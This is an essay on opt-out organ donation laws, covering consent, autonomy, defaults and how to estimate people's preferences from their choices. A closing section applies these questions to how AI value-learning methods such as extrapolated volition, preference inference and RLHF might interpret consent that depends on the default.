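Saunders would still let people opt out, even for bad reasons. He compares someone who opts out for no good reason to a person who won't rescue a drowning child because it would mean getting wet. The refusal is wrong, but patients can also refuse medical treatment for bad reasons, and doctors respect their decision.

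Potts, Verheijde and colleagues objected that such a policy would wrongly take organs from some people and lead to totalitarianism. In *Normative consent and organ donation* (2011), Saunders replied that an explicit refusal may still be binding. Manson, in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, agrees that the charge of totalitarianism fails, and gives the example of a dictator who orders everyone to cut down their trees for the state but lets anyone refuse.

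Manson's own criticism is more damaging. When something invalidates a refusal, usually nothing changes. If a gangster forces you to refuse a contract, your refusal may be void, but you still haven't signed the contract. And even if someone ought to consent, that doesn't give others permission to act. It may be wrong of me not to give a poor person something I hardly use, but that doesn't entitle him to take it.

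Saunders could avoid this problem by saying that surgeons don't need consent and may take anyone's organs unless the person has forbidden it. Manson considers this version coherent but points out that it leaves almost no role for consent, since only people who had opted out and then changed their minds could give it. Saunders defends the name "consent" partly because the power to opt out keeps some connection with the person's will.

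Manson is right that "normative consent" is the wrong name, but the argument may still work without it. If we have a strong duty to help others when doing so is almost no burden to us, perhaps the law should permit the use of organs by default. The opt-out then has to protect people for whom donation would be a real burden, such as those whose religion forbids it, and it can do so only if they know about it. The organs of a devout person who never heard of the law could be taken just like those of someone who couldn't be bothered to object, although Saunders would excuse only the devout person from the duty.

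### Does a default respect people's autonomy?

Even if an opt-out law secured valid consent, it might do so in an objectionable way. In *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies*, MacKay and Robinson (2016) argue that a default takes advantage of people's tendency to leave things as they are. They think this fails to respect people's capacity to reason for themselves, because the default influences their decision without giving them a reason. They call the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against a policy but other considerations can outweigh it.

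This criticism also applies to opt-in, since not being a donor is also a default. MacKay and Robinson extend it to voluntary active choice, which asks people whether they want to donate but lets them skip the question. Mandated choice avoids the problem because it has no default, but it forces people to answer. MacKay later proposed judging each policy by how strongly it influences a choice and how much that choice matters. According to MacKay and Saylor's *Nudging in Donation Policies*, mandated choice is only slightly wrong by this standard, because it removes only the freedom not to state a preference, which has little value. Opt-in and opt-out can each be anywhere from slightly to very wrong, depending on how much the default influences people.

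Sunstein's *Autonomy by Default* replies that defaults are everywhere and usually harmless. Printers come with default settings, and some American states register people to vote automatically. He argues that such defaults don't reduce anyone's autonomy and give people more time for decisions they care about. MacKay responds that a default can make people more autonomous overall and still fail to respect their autonomy when it steers them. Morar and Kelly's *Nudging and the Ecological and Social Roots of Human Agency* also objects to MacKay and Robinson, on the grounds that they imagine people reasoning on their own, when we always reason with help from our surroundings.

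Sunstein thinks that if opt-out organ donation is wrong, it is because of what it takes from people. Suppose the tax authority gave 1% of everyone's income to charity unless they opted out. Sunstein reports that strong majorities in the United States and several European countries disapprove of making charitable donations the default. They seem to think that people should lose money only if they have explicitly agreed, and many feel the same about their organs.

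Sunstein's explanation fits the evidence on defaults better. In Massachusetts, the opt-in default hardly seems to have influenced people who were facing the question of whether to become donors. Opt-out laws change who is recorded as a donor mostly by including people who never face the question. A French adult who has never heard of presumed consent isn't reasoning about donation at all, so the law doesn't bypass his reasoning, and any complaint he has would be that nobody asked him.

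### Consent without approval

Simmons warns against confusing consent with approval. Consent, in the sense that creates rights and obligations, is an act, while approval is an attitude, and people can consent to things they dislike. A board member who prefers Thursdays might not object to a Tuesday meeting because she doesn't want to be the only one complaining, but she still has to come. Edward adds that if consent required inner approval, people could escape their obligations far too easily by saying they had never really approved.

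Tacit consent, then, could give surgeons permission to remove a silent person's organs without showing that the person supported donation. Such cases are probably common, since many of the people in HRSA's survey who did not support organ donation did not say they would opt out either. If they stayed silent under a law that met all of Simmons's conditions, they would have consented to something they don't support.

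If Gill's argument succeeds, it justifies taking organs from all 100 silent people, even though he openly accepts that 30 of them were unwilling. Saunders's argument from duty doesn't depend on what any of the 100 wanted, and he counts it as an advantage that nobody has to worry about what the dead person would have chosen.

Cohen's argument comes closest to a claim about approval because it depends on what people want. But his evidence is that most people tell pollsters they are willing to donate, and Americans said so under an opt-in law. The polls justify a guess about what a silent person wants, and that guess would be much the same if the law did not treat silence as consent.

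## Can a person's own preference be recovered when the choice depends on the default?

Some economists have tried to improve on guesses from polls by studying people's choices, even those influenced by a default. Suppose a woman would stay off the donor register under opt-in and stay on it under opt-out. Her two choices conflict, so at most one can match what she wants, and she may have no settled preference.

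### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves" rather than by an official. Sunstein (2017) explains this standard with invented cases in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*. In one, a professor named Edna thinks it would be a terrific idea to join her university's pension plan but has never got round to it. She is very glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically, because the default gives her what she already wanted.

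Mary's case is harder. She is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't settle which default to choose for Mary, because she would call herself better off with either. In such cases he would look directly at people's welfare, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He adds that the standard still rules out any default that people end up disliking.

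An opt-out law meets the standard if the people it adds to the register are like Edna, but the standard is inconclusive if they are like Mary. Nobody can ask donors afterwards whether they are glad they donated.

The standard also leaves out the patients who receive the organs. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) group nudges towards donor registration with nudges against littering, since both serve a public goal and neither corrects people's mistakes about their own interests. A law could save many lives and still fail the standard. But if most people already want to donate, an opt-out law both gives them what they want and provides organs for patients, so a government may feel less need to argue for it in public.

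### What the preference has to be like

Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, set out three requirements that a person's latent preference must meet before this standard can justify a switch to opt-out:

1. The preference exists, is strict and is fairly stable. Someone who doesn't mind either way gains nothing from the switch, and someone who keeps changing their mind gains nothing lasting.
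2. It takes account of everything the person cares about. Alice wants to donate because it saves lives, and wants not to because of a religious belief. Neither wish alone tells us what she would decide.
3. It comes before the nudge. If the new default creates the preference, the law can't claim to be giving people what they already wanted.

Whether people meet these requirements depends on why they stay with the default. One reason is inertia. A woman who has decided to donate but keeps putting off the form will be on the register only under opt-out. Switching from opt-in to opt-out gives her what she wanted, and the standard can justify the switch.

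If a person has been putting off the decision itself, she has no preference yet and the argument fails. Beraldo and Karpus consider a weaker standard for such people. Suppose she likes helping others, has no religious objection and doesn't care what happens to her corpse, and only queasiness stops her from thinking about donation. We might then predict, perhaps accurately, what she would want if she made herself decide, but she never made that decision.

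According to Beraldo and Karpus, a person's preference can also be recovered when loss aversion explains the default effect. Suppose Bob values keeping his organs more when the law lets him keep them by default. This outweighs his wish to donate under opt-in but not under opt-out. If he says in a survey that he is willing to donate, we could take that as his latent preference and treat his reluctance under opt-in as a distortion.

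This is the least convincing step in their argument, and they admit that it isn't obvious what a loss-averse person's latent preference is. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, Bob may be too attached to his organs under opt-in or not attached enough under opt-out. His survey answer doesn't settle this, because he gave nothing up by answering.

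Beraldo and Karpus think the standard can never justify switching to opt-out for people who treat the default as a recommendation. Some of these people have no preference of their own, so they fail the first requirement. Others have a settled preference for doing whatever policymakers recommend. They satisfy it by not donating under opt-in and by donating under opt-out, so changing the law does not satisfy it any better.

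A population probably includes all these kinds of people, in unknown proportions. Beraldo and Karpus suggest that surveys should ask people whether they have already decided, whether they have been postponing the decision, and whether they would defer to policymakers. The usual question of whether people are willing to donate is not enough, because their answers may reflect only part of what matters to them. For example, in research on shopping, most consumers say they would stop buying a brand that used child labour, but far fewer do.

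### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) defines a person's welfare by what the person chooses, without relying on latent preferences. It separates the options from the conditions of choice, which economists often call frames, such as the timing, the order of the options or a prominent default. A frame may change what someone chooses, but it shouldn't matter to a planner choosing on that person's behalf.

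Bernheim and Rangel count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the frame. By this criterion, someone who would make the same choice under either default, whether to donate or to refuse, is better off with that choice. For a person who follows the default, the criterion ranks neither outcome above the other, so it can't determine whether changing the law makes that person better or worse off. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity and prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice would leave even more undecided.

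They do allow some choices to be discarded, for instance those made when a person was confused or manipulated. A French adult's silence would be an obvious one to discard if he had never heard of presumed consent. Difficult paperwork might be another reason to discard silence, but it can keep willing people off the register under opt-in and unwilling people on it under opt-out, so discarding silence for that reason would support neither default.

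### Estimating preferences from two groups

To apply this criterion directly, a researcher would have to see the same person choose under both defaults. Usually one group faces opt-in and a different group faces opt-out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what such data can reveal under four assumptions:

1. The default can change what people choose, but not which option they prefer.
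2. The two groups are comparable, as they are when researchers assign people at random.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what they choose.
4. The default pushes people only towards itself, so nobody would donate under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

With these assumptions, anyone who goes against the default must be a consistent chooser, meaning someone who would make the same choice under either default. Let *s* be the share who consent under opt-in and *t* the share who consent under opt-out. Then *s* is the share who would donate under either default, 1 − *t* is the share who would refuse under either, and *t* − *s* is the share who follow the default. The share of consistent choosers who want to donate is

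*s* / (*s* + 1 − *t*)

The share of the whole population who want to donate must lie between *s*, if none of the default followers want to, and *t*, if all of them do.

The table applies this to Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment and to the average effective consent rates on their chart, which are 15.2% for the four opt-in countries and 97.6% for the seven opt-out countries.

| | 2003 experiment | Country averages |
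|---|---|---|
| Would donate under either default | 42% | 15.2% |
| Would refuse under either default | 18% | 2.4% |
| Follow the default | 40% | 82.4% |
| Willing, among consistent choosers | 70% | 86% |
| Willing, in the whole population | 42% to 82% | 15% to 98% |

In the experiment, 60 of every 100 people make the same choice under either default, and 42 of those 60 want to donate. The other 40 follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want. The share of people willing to donate could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 82%, so we can't conclude that most people are willing. Allowing for sampling error in groups of 54 and 61 people widens the range to roughly 29% to 92%.

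When Johnson and Goldstein asked the question with no default, 79% said yes, which is within the range. If 79% is the true share, 37 of the 40 default followers are willing to donate, a higher proportion than the 70% of consistent choosers. But the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for the 79% and about 13 for the 70%, so the true shares may be the same.

### Why the country averages say so little

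A range of 15% to 98% excludes almost nothing. The 86% describes only consistent choosers, who are fewer than 18 in every 100 people, and it depends heavily on which countries we compare. Comparing Denmark with Sweden gives 23% of them willing to donate, while comparing Germany with Austria gives 99.8%. Yet in the Eurobarometer a few years later, Swedes were far more willing to donate than Austrians.

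These pairings break the second assumption, since Danes and Swedes are different people with different hospitals and registers. They also show that consistent choosers may not represent everyone else. A willing person counts as consistent only if they would sign up under opt-in, and an unwilling person only if they would object under opt-out. If objecting is harder than signing up, or fewer people know about it, many unwilling people will count as default followers, and the consistent choosers will look much keener on donation than the population is. This problem was smaller in the experiment, where everyone had read the question and could switch with one click.

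### If the assumptions are wrong

The fourth assumption may fail for people who would gladly sign up when asked but object when the state presumes they are willing. In HRSA's survey, 53.8% of Americans had signed up, and 23.7% of those said they would opt out under presumed consent. About 13 of every 100 Americans therefore seem willing to donate under opt-in but not under opt-out. Some of them probably misunderstood the question, but the assumption can't be taken for granted.

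Goldin and Reck also work out what can be inferred without assuming that nobody would choose against the default under both opt-in and opt-out. In the 2003 experiment, up to 18 of every 100 people could choose this way. They would be all of the 18 who refused under opt-out and 18 of the 42 who consented under opt-in. Only 24 people would then donate under both defaults, and nobody would refuse under both. The share of people willing to donate could be anywhere from 24% to 100%, while the share among those who choose the same way under both defaults would be at least 70%.

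The first assumption fails if people take the default as advice and change their minds about what is best. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened in the pension plan they studied, because employees who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. No comparable check exists for organ donation. McKenzie and colleagues found that people do read advice into the default there, so an implied recommendation is a problem for this method as well as for Beraldo and Karpus's standard.

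The third assumption can fail too, because the method removes only the effect of the default. If a man would refuse under either rule because he wrongly believes that doctors let registered donors die, the method counts him as preferring to refuse.

### Learning more about default followers

To narrow the range, researchers have to learn or assume something about the people who follow the default. Goldin and Reck tried this with the pension plan of a large American firm that began enrolling new staff automatically in 1998. The share who joined was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. By their method, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those wanted to join.

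They then assumed that default followers want the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race. On that basis, 70.9% of the followers and 75.0% of all employees wanted the pension. An alternative model, in which people make an active choice only when enough is at stake for them, gave 56.1% for the followers and 69.2% for all employees. Under both methods, a clear majority was in favour, though the estimates for the followers differ by almost 15 percentage points. Similar assumptions would be riskier for organ donation, because religion, family and trust in hospitals influence people's decisions and are harder to measure than pay or age.

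A second approach is to change how easily the default influences people without changing what they want. Suppose researchers gave some participants more time to decide, and consent rose from 42% to 50% under opt-in and fell from 82% to 70% under opt-out. The gap between the defaults would have halved from 40 points to 20, so of every 100 participants, 20 of the 40 who had followed the default would now choose for themselves. Eight of those 20 would account for the rise in consent under opt-in, and the other 12 for the fall under opt-out, so 40% of this group would want to donate.

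These numbers are invented, but the experiment is feasible, and White and colleagues found that defaults had less effect on slower decisions. We would still learn nothing about the preferences of the 20 people who keep following the default.

### Is there a preference to recover?

The discussion of default followers so far assumes that each has a preference the default conceals. Infante and colleagues think economists are not justified in assuming this. In their view, much of behavioural economics pictures a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has settled preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, weak self-control and other failings. On this picture, correcting for the distortions should reveal the agent's preferences.

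They test this picture with a thought experiment. Joe picks cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is there. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited intelligence, perfect self-control and complete information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no fact about how much pleasure is worth how much health. If his reasons leave the choice open, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave him just as easily influenced by the display.

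The choice about organ donation seems at least as open as the choice between cake and fruit. Someone could know the law, understand the surgery and be able to switch with one click, but still feel both sympathy for patients and dread at the thought of being cut open. If nothing settles how to weigh these feelings, it would be reasonable to go along with either default. The 40% who followed the default in the experiment might then include many people with no underlying preference for or against donating.

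Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary when energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices. Price ranks those options regardless of how the customer sees them, but nothing similar ranks the options in organ donation.

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, adds that Thaler and Sunstein have no independent test of whether people are choosing in error. In *Nudge*, they point out that obesity is harmful, infer that many people must be choosing their diet badly, and conclude that a nudge would help those people by their own standards. Similarly, deaths from a lack of organs show that more donors would be good for patients, but not that people who haven't signed up are failing to do what they really want.

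Sunstein argues that people whose choice depends on a nudge will be content with whatever it leads them to choose. In his example, Thomas agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but would decline if the doctor stressed what he could lose by having it. Sugden points out in his reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), that Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery and wish he had chosen differently. If Thomas's judgement depends on the context, his doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in.

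### Replies to the sceptics

Sunstein thinks it is often perfectly reasonable to suppose that people have preferences that ignorance or bias stops them from acting on. This is surely true of some potential donors, probably including many who joined the Massachusetts registry when asked. Sugden's objection is stronger against the claim that everyone who follows the default has such a preference.

Another reply keeps the idea of correcting preferences but drops the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. Economists could then describe someone's preferences as inconsistent without imagining a perfect reasoner inside the person. This deals with the psychological complaint, but we can't infer what a default follower wants from consistency alone, because she could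 become consistent by donating under both laws or by refusing under both.

*Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* concedes that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and defends a different standard for judging when they choose badly. That standard may justify some nudges, but it doesn't support the claim that an opt-out law simply carries out what people already wanted.

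Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is less vulnerable to Sugden's objection because it never refers to latent preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that the criterion survives this objection if economists rethink why they want to respect people's choices. Infante and colleagues find the criterion "rather unhelpful" when choices conflict, and think that discarding suspect choices reintroduces the search for purified preferences.

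It may be right to give no answer about the preferences of people who follow the default. Goldin and Reck say that if these people have no relevant preference, the analysis should stop at the estimate for consistent choosers. In the 2003 experiment, that means 42% wanted to donate, 18% did not, and there is no answer for the other 40%. A sceptic can accept this without believing in an inner agent, and it claims no more than the choices support. An opt-out law could still be a good way to treat the 40%, but it would have to be justified by something other than their preferences, such as the needs of patients.

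Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people, rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. By that standard, opt-in and opt-out might be equally acceptable wherever people know the rule and can easily change their status, while Chile's notary requirement would count against its law. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative also has limitations.

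### Is active choice one more frame?

Asking everyone to answer yes or no might seem to avoid the problem. Beraldo and Karpus favour mandated choice and give four reasons:

- People who have a preference should find the question easy. Those who struggle with it probably had none, and they are the best people to work one out.
- If most people want to donate, opt-out makes fewer mistakes than opt-in, but asking everyone should make almost none.
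- Families often refuse because they don't know what their relative wanted, and an answer would tell them.
- Governments already require some choices of this kind, such as taking out health insurance.

The third reason is strong because families give far more weight to a recorded yes than to silence. The second depends on each answer matching a preference the person already had, which is in dispute. Someone who makes up her mind at the motor vehicle office forms her preference only when she is asked. Her answer therefore can't show what she wanted all along, by Beraldo and Karpus's own third requirement.

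A yes/no question is also a frame, because somebody chose its wording, the order of its answers, and when and where to ask it. An unregistered American starts as a non-donor, so loss aversion can still influence her answer. Goldin and Reck see little reason to think that any one frame gets everybody to pick what they most prefer when defaults or the order of options affect choices. The evidence on donation supports their caution. Asking without a default produced 79% consent in the hypothetical experiment, but in Massachusetts, where registrations were real, it produced no more of them than an opt-in box.

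If active choice is treated as a third frame alongside opt-in and opt-out, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion identifies a preference only for people who would give the same answer under all three. By that test, at most 42% of participants in the 2003 experiment could be counted as donors and at most 18% as refusers. The preferences of the rest would remain undetermined, even though 79% of participants in the active-choice condition agreed to donate.

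Active choice has an advantage over both defaults because the person has at least given an answer. But a forced yes or no can hide that someone hasn't decided. When Virginia required people to choose, it gave them a way to avoid answering yes or no. Without that option, the state would presumably have recorded many undecided people as donors or refusers.

Asking people more than once would help separate settled answers from improvised ones. In Massachusetts, almost no registered donors left the register when researchers asked again, so a recorded yes seems stable enough to meet the first requirement. People who were not registered were much more likely to change their status. Researchers could ask the same people again some months later, changing the wording and the order of the answers and including "I have not decided" as an option. A yes both times would be much better evidence of a preference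 than a default can be.

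## Should an AI count default-dependent consent as a moral verdict?

A person who says yes twice, under different wordings, has probably decided what should happen to their own organs. Some researchers want AI systems to go beyond such answers and infer what people would judge if they knew more and had thought longer. Such a system could learn from registers, surveys and laws, and it would have to decide how to interpret the recorded consent of the many people whose choice depends on the default.

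*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) made the best-known proposal of this kind. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's "volition" is therefore box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

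The proposal resembles ideal-adviser theories in ethics, which hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of that person would want for them. These theories attract philosophers who doubt that values exist independently of what anyone cares about but still think people can be mistaken about their own values.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which extrapolating a person's wishes can become unreliable. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, "spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. A woman who has decided to donate but never filled in the form is an easy case, because she would agree at once with an AI that listed her as willing. Someone who would accept either default is a harder case. If more thought could lead them to either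 answer, the spread is large, and Yudkowsky's AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

The proposal also gives little weight to weak or confused preferences. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. By that standard, Austria's 99.98% consent rate on the 2003 chart would count for very little, since most of those Austrians had never expressed a preference.

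### What the system would have to learn from

A donor register contains people's choices about their own bodies and many entries that nobody chose. Even deliberately signing up is not a moral verdict, because people can do so without any opinion about what others should do.

Surveys can come closer to a moral verdict than donor registers can. Most people in the Danish survey agreed that anyone willing to receive an organ has a duty to be a donor, which is a judgement about everybody. An AI that learned only from Denmark's register would not have learned that most of them held this view.

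A society's choice of law is a third source of evidence. Swiss voters approved a soft opt-out, but they were judging how the state should treat people who hadn't recorded a choice, not donation itself. Most countries with opt-out laws never held a referendum on them.

An AI would make two mistakes if it concluded from Austria's opt-out register that nearly all Austrians think donation is right. It would be treating not opting out as a choice to donate, and treating a choice about one's own organs as a judgement about right and wrong.

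### Five ways to read a choice that follows the default

An AI could interpret the behaviour of a woman who would keep either default in at least five ways.

| Reading | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| The default biased her choice | Estimate what she would choose without it |
| She is indifferent | Let other considerations decide |
| She defers to lawmakers | Examine the lawmakers' reasons |
| She follows a social norm | Treat her silence as evidence of the norm |
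| She has no settled view | Record no answer |

Treating the default as a bias makes sense for people who had made up their minds but not acted, probably including many of those who joined the Massachusetts registry when researchers asked them. But correcting for inertia would move some people towards donation and others away from it, and the AI can't tell from the choice alone which group a person belongs to.

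Someone who is indifferent about donating should switch their choice for a tiny reward, such as a shorter queue at the motor vehicle office. Someone torn between sympathy for patients and dread of surgery probably wouldn't, because saving ten minutes wouldn't resolve that conflict. The mixed feelings that Johnson and Goldstein's participants described sound more like conflict than indifference. An AI that classed these people as indifferent would give their feelings no weight.

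If 80 people in 100 keep the default because they trust lawmakers, the AI has learned the government's judgement and those of the other 20 people. Counting 100 separate judgements would count the government's 80 times. Some evidence suggests that people see a donation default as advice, but there is little evidence that they follow it for that reason. The Dutch register also has a separate option for leaving the decision to relatives or another chosen person, so it is harder to assume that everyone who stays silent is delegating.

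Staying with the default may show what people regard as the social norm in their country. But the law may have created the appearance of that norm. When people hear that 99% of the population are donors, they may infer that nearly everyone chose to be one. People may also follow a norm they wouldn't approve of after thinking about it.

Many of the people in England who said they would only consider donating probably have no settled view. An AI may still have something to extrapolate from in their case. A woman with no view about donation may care about strangers, hold religious beliefs and want to spare her mother distress, and Yudkowsky's method is meant to work from values like these. Similarly, someone who has never heard of computers would still not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. The important question is whether the woman's other values would lead her to one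 answer about donation or leave several open.

All five kinds of people probably exist, so an AI that applied one reading to everybody would be wrong about many of them.

### Why more observation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even a capable AI can't work out the right reading from people's behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes.

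They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* describes what the person wants. The planner *p* describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. Together they produce the policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Here is how that works for someone who always keeps the default.

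| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To donate | Too inert to leave the default |
| Not to donate | Too inert to leave the default |
| Nothing in particular | Keeps the default automatically |
| Whatever status the law assigns | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever the law assigns | As badly as possible |

All five descriptions predict the same behaviour. The last is absurd, and people usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The last three descriptions can be derived directly from the behaviour, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. A realistic description of a person needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both the wants and the planner also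 adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an AI can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by good arguments, while the rest follows from proofs that assume a reasonable programming language. Errors could have serious consequences. According to a result by Everitt and colleagues cited in the paper, whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, it does at least half as badly as possible under some reward function.

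Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. "I want to be a donor" is evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is sensible, but the AI couldn't have learned it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and point out that humans must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone has acted against their own wishes. The economists' method for estimating preferences from two defaults also relies on such assumptions.

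Many systems for learning preferences assume "noisy rationality": people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes. Suppose an AI assumes that a person takes the better of two actions 60% of the time each day, and it observes someone who could object to being a donor but doesn't. Each day without an objection multiplies the odds that the person is willing by 60/40, or 1.5. After 30 days the odds have grown by a factor of about 190,000. But if the person has never heard of the law, the later days of silence add no evidence to the first, so the AI has no good reason to be almost certain.

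Researchers have tried building biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, into models of human choice and inferring them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an approach that starts from noisy rationality, then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Both approaches still need assumptions about people's irrationality, but those assumptions can be much closer to the truth.

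### Could correction throw away something real?

The same difficulty affects how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that these methods assume people's comparisons reflect a single true reward function, apart from noise. Someone whose choice reverses with the default doesn't fit that assumption.

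Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for such effects. Doing so seems to require a model in which the effect hides people's "true" values, and they question whether those values are real. They also worry that a correction could remove valuable information, or that someone could deliberately use it to remove inconvenient feedback.

The surge in French refusals after the Kentucky case shows how this could happen. A health ministry's AI might classify those refusals as panic and correct for them. Some may well have been panic, but the refusals also reflected how much people trusted hospitals, and the ministry would have an obvious interest in discounting that information. It would be safer to keep the original answers, publish the correction separately and say who chose it.

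An AI can also correct too little. Most people in France didn't know their country's rule, and an AI that doesn't adjust for this will count ignorance as consent. The objection to correcting answers is strongest when the correction replaces a person's answer with a different one, since marking the answer as uncertain loses much less information.

### Reflection can take different routes

Even with a perfect model of someone's mind, there might be no single answer to what they would endorse if they knew more, because the order in which they learned the same facts could change their conclusion. A man with no settled view might spend a day with families waiting for a transplant, then later read the federal findings about rushed organ recovery. He might see donation as a duty and the findings as a reason to improve hospitals. If he had read the findings first, he might have seen refusal as basic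 self-protection and the families' stories as pressure.

More information can correct a person's false belief about brain death, but it may not settle how much weight they should give sympathy over fear. An AI that simulated the person's reflection would have to choose the order in which they saw the evidence, how long they reflected and whom they argued with. Those choices could also act as defaults.

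If the designers let him choose the procedure, he may be as undecided about how to reflect as he is about donation, and he might choose a bad procedure, such as reading only what his friends recommend. They could instead use the procedure he would choose after reflecting properly, but they would first need to know what proper reflection is. His endorsing the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, since a successfully brainwashed person would also endorse what was done to him.

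If nearly all of a thousand different simulations of his reflection ended in approval, the AI could reasonably take that seriously, even without a perfect definition of reflection. If they split 600 to 400, the AI should report that spread. Majority rule would hide the uncertainty that Yudkowsky wants the system to detect.

Leaving the question pending is a problem in organ donation because surgeons have only a short time to recover the organs after a patient dies. If the AI gives no answer, the legal default or the family decides. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be cautious about a "yes" and to listen carefully for a "no". That protects a dead person who might have objected, but it gives no obvious weight to the patient who will die without a liver and would surely object to that.

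### Testing whether an answer holds up

An AI could at least check whether a person would give the same answer if irrelevant details changed or if they learned relevant facts. The table applies four tests to a deliberate yes on an American donor registry and to silence under an opt-out law.

| Does the answer stay the same... | A deliberate American yes | Silence under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| under either default? | Mostly, though 23.7% of registered donors say they would opt out under presumed consent | For about half of those who consented under opt-out in the 2003 experiment |
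| when the person has to choose? | Almost always in Massachusetts | Often not: 31% of Dutch adults registered a no once asked |
| after new information? | Usually, though removals rose after reports of failings | Less clear: French refusals rose tenfold after the Kentucky case |
| when someone asks again? | Almost always: six of 666 people left | There is no earlier answer to repeat |

The comparisons are rough. The 2003 experiment used hypothetical choices, and the figure of one half assumes that nobody would consent only under opt-in. The Dutch adults who registered a no had previously lived under opt-in, so they had not counted as consenting before. Still, a deliberate yes does much better than a default one, because the person has considered the question at least once.

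Refusals should be scrutinized as closely as consent. Most unregistered people in Massachusetts stayed off the registry when asked, so the refusal was probably genuine for many of them. An AI that tested only refusals, hoping to find more donors, would be using the tests to get the answer its designers wanted.

An answer that passes all four tests shows a stable preference about one's own body. Finding out what people think is right requires a moral question, such as whether it is wrong for a healthy adult to refuse, or whether the state may presume consent. The answers would need the same tests, because moral judgements may depend on the default too. Davidai and colleagues found that people see refusing to donate as a worse failure of responsibility where opt-out is the rule. If an Austrian would have judged a refusal less harshly had they grown up in Germany, knowing the same facts about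 transplants, the AI has reason to doubt both judgements.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to detect status quo bias, one source of that dependence. They define it as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, 60.2% of customers with the more reliable supply chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose their own service and 5.8% chose the other group's. A researcher who surveyed only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what Californians want.

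The test applies when someone thinks that raising or lowering a quantity would have bad consequences overall. They then consider whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think it would, they have to explain why the present level happens to be best. Only a few of the possible levels can be better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were among them.

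The reversal test is hard to apply to a donation default because the default has only two settings, not a range of values. One setting may simply be better, so a person can support opt-in without being biased toward the status quo. The closest equivalent is to ask a German who opposes switching to opt-out whether Austria should switch to opt-in. If she would leave both countries as they are, she should explain why, and she may have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden or risk of a change can justify keeping the status quo, and Brazil's experience suggests that a new consent law can badly damage trust.

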